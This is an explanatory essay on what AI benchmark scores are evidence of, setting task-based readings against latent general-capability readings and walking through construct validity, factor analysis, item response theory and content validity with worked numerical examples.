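# Do AI benchmarks measure specific tasks or a general capability behind them?

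## Two ways to read a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run a model on the items, mark its answers and report a score, usually the share of items the model got right. Developers, customers and regulators rely on these scores to judge what a model can do.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces benchmarking to DARPA, the US military research agency. DARPA had paid for years of work on machine translation and object recognition, in which researchers kept promising success within months or a few years and kept falling short. In the late 1980s, the agency began requiring them to work on narrow, concrete problems, build their systems on public data, and have those systems tested on data the researchers had not seen. Scores on specific tasks replaced grand claims about general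 intelligence. Such claims have since returned, and many researchers now cite benchmark scores as evidence that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind modern chatbots, have general capabilities.

How much we can conclude from a benchmark score depends on what it is evidence of. It may be evidence of how well a model does the benchmark's task and little else, or of an underlying ability that would show up in other work too.

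### A model that solves 60% of the exercises

Suppose a benchmark has 200 security exercises. Each is a small program with a deliberate flaw that the model has to find and exploit. One model solves 120, so it scores 60%.

The cautious conclusion is that if the benchmark's makers wrote another 200 exercises in the same way, the model should solve roughly 120 of them. All the exercises they might have written make up the task domain, and the *task reading* treats the score as evidence about performance in that domain.

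Someone else sees the same 60% and expects the model to write decent code, plan a long project and do well at mathematics. They think the exercises required an ability, perhaps holding a long chain of reasoning together, that the other work also requires. This *latent reading* treats the score as evidence about an ability that isn't observed directly and that also affects other tasks. Psychologists call an inferred attribute like this a construct.

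Both conclusions go beyond the 200 exercises, so both need assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M and the assumptions A together imply the inference I. They list three assumptions that are together sufficient for an inference to new items of the same kind. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out a model that saw the solutions in training. The items must be independent draws from the same population. And there must be enough items that chance has little effect on the score.

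Results on ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, suggest that this is harder than it sounds. Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set in 2019, copying the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and the accuracy of well-known models dropped by about 11% to 14% on the new pictures. They attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of pictures were collected. The models still ranked in the same order, so the original benchmark was a better guide to which models would do better on the new pictures than to how many each would get right.

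A task reader can also draw broader conclusions from these exercises, either about other security benchmarks or about finding software flaws in general. The first requires evidence that performance holds up across those benchmarks, and the second requires an argument that small programs with deliberate flaws resemble real software in the ways that matter. Both conclusions are still about a kind of task, though a broader one.

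The latent reading needs all of this and also a theory. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the theory has to explain what the construct is, how it relates to other constructs and why anyone should believe it exists, and the test has to include the behaviour that the theory links to the construct. In the security example, someone has to name the shared ability and explain why finding planted flaws and doing mathematics both use it. The exercises might test only a small part of that ability. The score might also depend on something unrelated, such as whether the model can use the command-line tools in the exercises.

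### Samples and signs

Personnel psychologists had this argument decades ago. An employer who needs a typist can ask applicants to type a letter or test their finger dexterity. The letter is a *sample* of the job, while the dexterity test is a *sign* of a trait that should help with it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) credits the terms to the psychologist Florence Goodenough. Paul Wernimont and John Campbell based a hiring method on this distinction in "Signs, Samples, and Criteria" (1968). They advised employers to search an applicant's work history for examples of the behaviour the job requires and, if there were none, to use a work sample or a simulation. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) quotes them regretting "the unfortunate marriage" between the standard way of validating tests and the use of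 tests as signs.

University admissions researchers later took up the idea, testing applicants on a small piece of the degree itself. *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors* explains that the more a test resembles the performance one wants to predict, the better it should predict it. *A trial studying approach to predict college achievement*, a paper on one such scheme, argues that "when you can reliably sample the criterion behaviour, we do not need traits", where the criterion is the later performance that matters. But it considers the method especially suited to admission to a particular programme, such as law or medicine. For American colleges, which admit students to study in general, it suggests combining the method with the SAT or ACT.

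A test that samples a task also measures broader traits. Typing a letter, for example, takes dexterity, spelling and patience. *Admission testing for higher education* describes a common assumption that sample-based tests depend heavily on the same traits that underlie the later performance. If so, one person can treat a test as a sample and draw conclusions about the task, while another treats it as a sign and draws conclusions about the underlying traits. The 60% score can be read in the same two ways.

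In *AI Evaluation* (2016, based on a 2014 lecture), José Hernández-Orallo brought the contrast into AI as task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation. He treats tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs. He defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets its owner do well across a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task but not sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. He would judge specialised systems by their task and general systems by their abilities, since people will use general systems for things nobody tested.

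A test score can be a misleading sign of general ability. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under 1,000 lines that recognised particular types of IQ question and ran a separate routine for each. It averaged about 96 over twelve tests, close to the human average, but Sanghi and Dowe insisted that it was not intelligent. For a person, that score would be fair evidence of ordinary reasoning ability in other settings, but the program could only answer the types of question it was written for. A link between score and ability that holds among people may not hold for software, so anyone who wants to rely on it for AI models has to show that it holds for them too.

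Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, dispute so clean a division between the two kinds of evaluation, because many specialised systems work among other agents and in changing surroundings, where even a specific task requires more general abilities. For example, a delivery robot that has only operated in empty corridors may score perfectly there but fail when it first encounters a crowd.

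Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, restates the distinction as performance-oriented against capability-oriented evaluation, and his example of a maze-solving system brings out what the second kind is for. One can report the percentage of mazes that the system solves. But that figure depends on the mazes. In the notation Hernández-Orallo uses, the average performance of a system π on a task M is

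Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where μ is a single item, R is the result on it, E is the expected value over repeated attempts, and p(μ) is the weight that the item carries. Put more weight on easy mazes and Φ goes up, with no change in the system. Burden would sooner report something like the largest maze the system can reliably solve, which should stay put whatever mix of mazes the tester picks. The price is that the tester has to know what makes a maze hard, and how difficulty and ability together produce success.

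Maze size, though, describes only mazes. One can infer it from a pattern of results, like any latent quantity, and still have no basis for predicting performance in chess or algebra. The latent reading differs from the task reading because it adds the claim that the inferred ability extends to other tasks.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl sort the ways of validating a test by what the tester cares about. An employer who sets a block-handling test cares about some later outcome rather than the blocks, so he checks whether the scores predict that outcome. A tester who is interested in the test behaviour itself needs *content validity*, which means defining a universe of items and showing that the test samples it. The task reading of a benchmark score relies on content validity. A tester who is interested in a quality behind the performance, one that no outcome or set of items fully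 defines, needs *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that quality.

In their worked example, students who score high on a test X also sweat more at the palms when told they have failed a psychology exam. That relationship can be used for prediction without interpreting X. If someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, however, a rival explanation is that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also take failure badly. The investigator therefore looks for cases where the two explanations would lead to different results. If X measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to their fraternity brothers and score high on an existing anxiety scale. If it measures ambition, a financial threat should produce a different pattern of sweating, and X should correlate with career aims. In the invented data, X correlates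 with tenseness and the anxiety scale but barely with career aims, so the investigator provisionally accepts the anxiety explanation.

The security score could also measure either reasoning or familiarity with published exploits. Only the first reading implies that a model with a high score should also do well at mathematics and on types of flaw that nobody has written up. Psychologists check such readings for convergent and discriminant validity: tests of the same concept should agree closely, and more closely than tests of different concepts.

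Some psychologists thought this approach unsound. Anne Anastasi, whom Cronbach and Meehl quote, called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. Cronbach and Meehl's best reply is an analogy with the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and it wasn't obvious that a column of mercury measured the same thing. But its readings matched felt warmth, observers agreed on them, and melting points came out regular. The kinetic theory of heat later explained why. The thermometer proved more trustworthy than the sense of touch people had first checked it against. Cronbach and Meehl add that counsellors often have to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has computed a correlation, and only a fairly general construct helps there.

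The practical point applies fully to general-purpose models, since people constantly give them work for which no benchmark exists. The thermometer is a weaker precedent, because people trust it in large part thanks to physics developed later. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that nobody has yet worked out how "cognition" in language models operates, or whether comparing it with human cognition makes sense. The latent reading therefore depends heavily on patterns in the scores.

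### What it takes to have a capability

Both readings of a score rely on a more modest claim, that the model *can* do a certain thing. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin analyse such claims in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, on their account, a model has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. The quotation marks around "tried" are theirs, and they do not mean to imply that the model has a will.

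They propose testing whether a model can add by varying the question. If the model is first asked for 23 + 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything gets the original sum right but fails the first check, so its right answer is no evidence that it can add.

The full definition also includes background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the settings for generating text. A model has the capability if, under some set of these conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A bad score under a clumsy prompt therefore does not show that the capability is missing. Cognitive scientists make the same distinction between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion.

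Suppose that, in the 200 exercises, 30 of the 80 failures were refusals, because the model declined anything that looked like hacking, and 20 of the 120 successes were solutions memorised from training data. Harding and Sharadin's procedure throws out both groups, which leaves 100 successes in 150 real attempts, or two in three. They would then repeat the test under other prompts and settings. How much success counts as reliable depends on the capability, and for a harmful one a single success may be worrying enough.

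Such corrections can be large. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three shortcuts explained most of its success, including answering yes whenever the sentences shared enough words. Its scores fell when researchers wrote items on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. In another case, GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs.

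A capability in this sense can be as narrow as adding two-digit numbers. The account helps a careful reader infer from a score that a model can find flaws in small programs, but by itself it gives no reason to expect that a model with one capability will have another.

### Three positions

People who do expect that disagree about how far it goes. Some think one general capability lies behind most of what a model does, so a better security score should raise expectations for code, planning, mathematics and even contract law. Others think models have several distinct abilities. In their view, we might learn a fair amount about a model's software engineering from its security score, because both draw on skill with code, but very little about its geometry. The two views are partly compatible. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which Hernández-Orallo describes, puts general intelligence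 at the top, broad abilities such as quantitative reasoning and short-term memory beneath it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

The task reading is a third position. A task reader can accept that models have one general capability or several abilities, but denies that a score on one kind of task is good evidence about another kind that nobody has checked. Suppose model A beats model B on the security exercises, and someone asks which of them will prove more theorems. Someone who believes in one general capability would predict A. Someone who believes in several abilities would first want to know whether the exercises and the proofs draw on the same ones. Factor analysis and item response theory, two statistical approaches to inferring abilities from scores, can help determine that. A task reader would test both models on theorems before answering.

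## How an ability is inferred from test scores

Factor analysis and item response theory both start from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Factor analysts use it to calculate a table of correlations, which show how closely the scores on two benchmarks rise and fall together across models. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line, and a correlation of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

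Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared the scores of 96 configurations of recent models (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. All 66 correlations between pairs of benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.79. Psychologists call this pattern a *positive manifold* and have known about it in people for more than a century.

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared children's standing in four school subjects, their musical ability and how finely they could tell two tones apart. He found these correlations:

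| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Some of these figures come from only 22 children, but every correlation is positive, and they fall in a fairly regular order. Every other measure correlates most strongly with classics. Spearman concluded that dissimilar subjects correlate because they all draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He added that the idea needed far more evidence before anyone accepted it even as a general principle, and he left open what the function was.

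### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea becomes a simple equation:

score = loading × factor + unique part

The factor is the unobserved ability, and each AI model has one value of it. The loading measures how strongly a benchmark score depends on the factor. The unique part covers everything else that affects the score, such as skills that only this benchmark requires, quirks of its format, and luck. The scores and the factor are both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The unique parts are assumed to be unrelated to the factor and to one another.

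If benchmarks correlate only through a single shared factor, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Suppose that coding, mathematics, science and law benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Coding should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with mathematics, at 0.63 with science and at 0.54 with law. Mathematics should correlate at 0.56 with science and 0.48 with law, and science should correlate at 0.42 with law.

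Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81%, 64%, 49% and 36%. Their average, 57.5%, is the share of the total variance that the factor explains. The remaining 42.5% is unique to individual benchmarks.

In practice, researchers know the correlations and must calculate the loadings from them. The square of coding's loading is the product of its correlations with mathematics and science, divided by the correlation between those two: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. Using mathematics and law instead gives 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48, which is also 0.81. A single-factor model requires these answers to agree, so the data can contradict it. In real data they never agree exactly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table of correlations.

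One can run a similar check on Spearman's table. If there is a single factor, the ratio of classics' correlations to those of mathematics should be the same in every column. It is nearly the same for French (1.24), English (1.22) and music (1.24), but it is 1.47 for pitch.

Once the loadings are known, a weighted sum of a model's scores estimates its factor value. Benchmarks with high loadings and little unique variance get more weight. In the example, coding gets about 51% of the weight, mathematics 24%, science 15% and law 10%.

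The choice of models can change the correlations even when the benchmarks require the same things. If we keep only models of fairly similar ability, so that the factor's spread is halved, the correlation between coding and mathematics drops from 0.72 to about 0.40. A leaderboard that mixes weak old models with strong new ones will therefore show a stronger common factor than a comparison of this year's best models.

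Noise in test scores lowers the correlations between them. Spearman tested a formula to correct for this by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, because both often missed. The man's repeated series correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives 1.00, the right answer, since they had aimed at the same bands. But the formula can overcorrect. In Spearman's school data, it twice gave correlations slightly above 1, which is impossible.

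### Principal components

Many AI researchers use principal component analysis instead. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The results often look like factors, but Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the method amounts to a factor model with the error term set to zero. It therefore has no separate term for variation unique to one benchmark. If a benchmark's odd answer format trips up some models, a factor model can attribute the effect to that benchmark, but principal component analysis has to mix it into the capability.

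In the example with four benchmarks, the first component captures 67% of the total variance, while the factor explains 57.5%. The difference is variance unique to individual benchmarks, which the component includes. Even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated and shared no ability, the first component would still capture at least 25% of the variance, as much as one benchmark contributes.

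The percentage of variance a factor explains depends on whether it is a share of total variance or of common variance, which is the variance that all the fitted factors explain together. In Zhu's data, the first component captures 79.4% of total variance. When Zhu fitted three factors, the first explained 74.5% of the common variance but about 65% of total variance. If Zhu had fitted only one factor, it would have explained 100% of the common variance by definition.

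### How many factors?

The usual rules for choosing the number of factors rely on eigenvalues. An eigenvalue measures how much variance a component captures, in units of one benchmark's variance, so a component with an eigenvalue of 2 captures as much variance as two benchmarks contribute. In the example, the first eigenvalue is 2.69 and the second is 0.60.

*Kaiser's rule* keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should explain more variance than a single test does. A *scree plot* shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the researcher looks for the point where the steep drop flattens. *Parallel analysis*, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the real eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size. In the common version, a factor is kept only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random data.

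Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, explain why Kaiser's rule finds too many factors. If the tests were unrelated and the sample were infinite, every eigenvalue would be exactly 1. In a real sample, some correlations arise by chance, and about half the eigenvalues end up above 1. With J tests and n test-takers, the largest should be about

(1 + √(J/n))²

For Zhu's 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, the random cutoff for the first eigenvalue comes to 1.83, close to the 1.79 that Zhu got by simulation. Zhu's first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the cutoff, while the second was 0.91, below its random cutoff of 1.57. Parallel analysis, Kaiser's rule and the scree plot therefore all supported keeping one factor. However, the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters, was best with four factors. Zhu attributes this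 to the fact that the criterion improves with any factor that improves the fit, even one that carries very little common variance.

Published counts vary just as much. Zhu cites an analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three factors in 29 models and 27 tasks, and one by Aviya Maimon and colleagues that found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The models and tasks differ, so the rule can't be the only reason the counts do. But Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule along with a threshold for cumulative variance, and Kaiser's cutoff of 1 does little to screen out chance in a table of that size, where the formula above gives a largest random eigenvalue of about 3.4.

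Parallel analysis can make the opposite mistake and find too few factors. Braeken and van Assen note that this happens when the factors correlate strongly and each has only a few tests. Suppose models have two abilities that correlate at 0.8, and four benchmarks measure each ability with loadings of 0.8. Benchmarks of the same ability then correlate at 0.64, and benchmarks of different abilities at 0.51. The second eigenvalue is 0.87, so Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both report a single factor, even with unlimited data.

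Related AI abilities may well correlate that strongly, and few are measured by many benchmarks. So when parallel analysis finds one factor, that is good evidence of a large shared component, but much weaker evidence that no separate abilities exist.

### Rotation and bifactor models

Once researchers settle on two or more factors, they must also choose how to *rotate* them. With two factors, each benchmark can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its loadings. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the positions of the points or the correlations that the model implies. Researchers usually look for axes that give each benchmark a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the rest, because such factors are easier to name.

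Suppose two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.74, two mathematics benchmarks also correlate at 0.74, and every coding benchmark correlates at 0.24 with every mathematics benchmark. Each row of this table reproduces those correlations, apart from rounding:

| Description | Loadings of coding benchmarks | Loadings of mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a contrast between the subjects | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.70 and −0.50 |
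| Two uncorrelated abilities | 0.85 and 0.14 | 0.14 and 0.85 |
| Two abilities that correlate at 0.32 | 0.86 and 0 | 0 and 0.86 |
| A general factor plus one specific factor per subject | 0.49 general, 0.71 coding | 0.49 general, 0.71 mathematics |

The same correlations fit a general capability (first row) and several abilities (second row) equally well. Choosing between the two descriptions requires other evidence or a theory.

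The second row comes from an orthogonal rotation, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated, and the third from an oblique rotation, which lets them correlate. Zhu chose an oblique rotation because an orthogonal one splits shared variance among artificially independent factors, which hides any general factor.

The last row is a *bifactor model*, in which every benchmark loads on a general factor and groups of benchmarks also load on narrower factors that are independent of it. Spearman's data had something like this. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, what the Latin exercises shared overlapped by only 74% with what the French ones shared, and the remaining 26% was specific to each language. Kearns describes how David Ilić and Gilles Gignac settled on a similar structure for language models, with a general factor behind every benchmark and one narrower factor for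 reading, writing and domain knowledge.

Ilić and Gignac used *confirmatory* factor analysis. They decided beforehand which benchmarks should depend on which abilities and set the other loadings to zero. In *exploratory* analysis, all the loadings are estimated and the researcher names the factors afterwards. A confirmatory model is easier to reject, because a wrong guess about the abilities makes it fit the data badly. Ilić and Gignac's first model, which used a set of abilities borrowed from a theory of human intelligence, did fit badly.

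### Item response theory

Factor analysis works best when every model has a score on every benchmark. Leaderboards are rarely that complete, because developers drop benchmarks that have become too easy and seldom run old models on new ones. School examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different exam papers, and they solve it with item response theory.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a version for whole benchmarks, which the research group Epoch AI uses for its single capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

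performance = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

With α = 1, a score of 88% means that C − D is about 2, 50% means that it is 0, and 27% means that it is about −1. These differences let us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model X scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. The hard benchmark must then be 2 units more difficult. Model Y takes only the hard benchmark and scores 27%, so it is 1 unit below X. Model Z takes only the easy one and also scores 27%, so it is 3 units below X. Y and Z have the same raw score, but Y's estimated capability is 2 units higher. The formula also predicts that Y would score about 73% on the easy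 benchmark.

All of this depends on A, the only model that took both tests, and on the assumption that one capability determines the scores on both. If the hard benchmark consists of security exercises and the easy one of school mathematics, and B had a lot of extra training on security, it might do much worse than 73% on the mathematics. The formula gives each model only one C, so it can't represent B being good at one thing and bad at another. Evidence for a general capability therefore has to come from how accurate the predictions are, not from the fact that all models can be put on one scale.

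A benchmark's slope measures how sharply it separates models whose ability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. As a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better for comparing two models near 145, but WeirdML can still distinguish models much further from that level, where almost all of them would score near 0% or 100% on ARC-AGI.

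The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every C and every D would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets both by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Multiple-choice tests need one more parameter, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. The three-parameter version, which Kearns adapts to benchmarks, starts the curve at the score expected from guessing. With four options per question, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 62.5%.

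Item response theory is similar to factor analysis once the scores are converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The formula then becomes αC − αD, a straight line in C whose slope, α, corresponds to a factor loading.

### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

None of these methods can show what the inferred ability is. A factor with high loadings on three mathematics benchmarks might reflect mathematical reasoning or skill at answering short questions with numerical answers. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate the two, they propose measuring each of several traits by several methods.

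Suppose we measure security and mathematics, each with a multiple-choice quiz and with long hands-on tasks. Convergent validity requires a substantial correlation between the security quiz and the hands-on security tasks. Suppose it is 0.70. Campbell and Fiske set three further requirements for discriminant validity. The 0.70 should be higher than the correlation between the security quiz and the hands-on mathematics tasks, which share neither subject nor format. It should also be higher than the correlation between the two quizzes, which share only a format. Finally, the traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern whichever method we use.

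If the two quizzes correlate at 0.85, the security quiz fails the second comparison because it correlates more strongly with the other quiz than with another test of security.

Real tests often fail such comparisons. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyse, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have measured mostly how much the children liked each other, or some other effect of the rating method.

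A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with tests of other abilities. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test was meant to measure something other than ordinary mental ability. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching subtests of a mental alertness test. These results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

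Kearns applies the same standard to AI. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with a benchmark of geography or history trivia, the scores may still reflect a general capability, but they are not evidence of a specifically mathematical one.

### A cause of the scores or a summary of them

Even if the tests pass, there are two ways to understand the resulting number. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, distinguish reflective models from formative ones. In a *reflective* model, the latent variable causes the scores. For example, dominant people agree with the statement "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant. In a *formative* model, the scores make up the variable. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases someone's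 status rather than resulting from it.

An average over ten benchmarks is formative, meaning that the scores define it. Replacing one benchmark with another creates a different average, which may still be good for choosing a chatbot. But if a general capability causes the scores, replacing a benchmark only changes how well we measure that capability. Borsboom (2006) points out that principal components are also formative. They are sums of scores, and a sum can't cause the scores that go into it.

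Factor analysis and item response theory are normally reflective, and Borsboom and colleagues argue that these methods only make sense if the latent variable really exists. Someone who estimates that model A is more capable than model B has to allow that the estimate may be wrong, which is only possible if there is a fact about which is more capable. Borsboom and colleagues also argue that treating the number as just a useful device for prediction leaves it unexplained why the predictions succeed. That seems right, though a buyer who only needs the predictions doesn't need that explanation.

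A good statistical fit does not show that the variable exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration by Wood, who in 1978 treated people's coin tosses as answers to test items. The results perfectly fitted the Rasch model, an item response model in which all slopes are equal, even though nobody has an ability to toss heads. The tosses fit because they are independent of one another, which is what the model predicts for people of equal ability. *Formative and Reflective Models* argues that Rasch analysis can't distinguish a variable that causes the scores from one that is composed of them, because it uses only associations.

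A good fit also doesn't show whether the variable is a continuous scale or a set of distinct groups. Take the four benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and suppose that models fall into two equally large groups instead of along a continuous scale of ability. The strong group averages 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in coding, 0.8 in mathematics, 0.7 in science and 0.6 in law, and the weak group is equally far below. Within each group, scores on the different benchmarks are unrelated. The correlations across all models are then 0.72, 0.63, 0.54, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the same as with a continuous factor. Borsboom and colleagues give the general version of this result, which implies that the five factors of personality research could equally well be six types of people.

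Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) list several other possible causal explanations. For example, tests may draw on partly overlapping processes, or abilities may affect one another directly.

Even if a single latent variable explains the differences *between* test-takers, it may not describe what happens inside any one of them. In an example from Borsboom and colleagues, we can use a factor model to infer that Einstein scored higher than someone else because he was more intelligent. We can't use it to infer how he arrived at his answers, even if the result is replicated a thousand times. Height is different, because if we put Einstein in platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown that raising one person's intelligence would similarly give him the scores of a more intelligent person.

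Security and mathematics scores may rise together across the models on a leaderboard. Yet if a developer gives one model more training on security exercises, its security score may go up while its mathematics score doesn't change. To find out, the developer has to train the model and run both tests again, which is at least possible with AI models.

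## The case for reading a score as a measure of its own task

If extra training raised a model's security score but not its mathematics score, a security team would still take notice. The model would have become better at breaking into software, whether or not its general capability had improved.

Many tasks matter in themselves. A company that buys a model to prepare tax returns wants correct tax returns. A government that fears a model could help someone make a biological weapon has reason to worry even if the model is bad at other tasks. When doing the task is itself the product or the harm, the most direct evidence comes from having the model do it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives an extreme example, Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. If the café goes bankrupt, interpreting that result doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

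Most benchmarks are less direct because they use a limited number of items to represent a larger set of tasks. Educational psychologists worked out long ago what this requires.

### Criterion-referenced testing and content validity

In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished two kinds of test in an article called "Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes". School tests at the time were mostly what he called *norm-referenced*, meaning that they ranked pupils against each other. A teacher could tell from a score at the 90th percentile that a pupil had beaten 90% of a comparison group, but not whether the pupil could do long division. A *criterion-referenced* test, like a driving test, compares a person's performance with a fixed standard instead of with other people's performance. The criterion is that standard, not a later outcome that the test should predict.

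The two kinds of test need different items. A question that every pupil answers correctly is useless for ranking them, but a teacher hopes for that result after a good course. Likewise, if every model on a leaderboard solves a security exercise, a factor analyst has to leave it out, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. A security team would want to keep it, since anyone with access to any of those models could carry out that attack.

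Suppose someone draws 200 exercises at random from a large domain and a model solves 60% of them. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the model would probably solve between 53% and 67% of the whole domain. The estimate doesn't depend on how the model gets its answers, whether by reasoning or by using a separate trick for each type of exercise.

The calculation does assume that the exercises represent the domain, a property called content validity. To establish it, test makers describe the domain, divide it into parts, decide how much each part should count, choose items from every part and ask experts to check the result. Suppose that 150 of the 200 exercises involve web applications and 50 involve memory errors, and that the model solves 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. It then solves 105 + 15 = 120 exercises, or 60%. For a company whose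 software contains the two kinds of flaw in equal numbers, the right estimate is 50%, which comes from giving the two groups equal weight. Adding another 10,000 exercises in the original mix would only make the wrong figure more precise.

A criterion-referenced test also needs a standard, and the standard depends on the task. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, while one might want 99% for deciding which mushrooms to eat. An average of the two scores would hide whether the accuracy on mushrooms was high enough.

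### Why no benchmark covers everything

Raji and colleagues think AI researchers are wrong to treat a dataset as a test of general vision or general language understanding, because any dataset is finite, and particular people made it at a particular time from whatever data they could get. They compare such a dataset to the museum in the Sesame Street book that gives their paper its title. Grover is told the museum contains everything in the whole wide world, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

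Their two main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tests. ImageNet's creators wanted to cover the world of objects, but 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators asked colleagues informally for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down to eight or nine tasks, partly for practical reasons such as licensing and file formats. All were in English. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

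Raji and colleagues argue that more data would not make a benchmark a measure of general capability. A sample has to come from some population, and "everything" isn't a population that anyone can list or draw from. They recommend using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks in a stated context. To investigate broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or building test items that vary one feature at a time.

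This seems decisive against treating a benchmark as a sample of everything, but it is weaker against the latent reading, which treats scores as effects of an ability. A doctor can infer an infection from a temperature and a blood count without examining every organ, but the doctor knows why infections raise temperatures. Raji and colleagues argue that if these benchmarks tested general abilities, their makers would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of those abilities, which GLUE's makers did not do. A believer in general capability could now answer that scores on dozens of benchmarks rise together, regardless of who chose the tasks. Their 2021 argument doesn't cover that evidence.

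### Breadth without intelligence

People who distrust talk of general intelligence may still want to know how broadly useful a model is. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose keeping generality and dropping intelligence as its explanation. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)], with t drawn from Q

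Here f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. If a firm's work is 50% drafting, 30% spreadsheets and 20% translation, and a model scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 on them, its generality for that firm is the weighted average, 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.76. Like any average of scores, this number is formative, meaning that it is defined by the scores that go into it.

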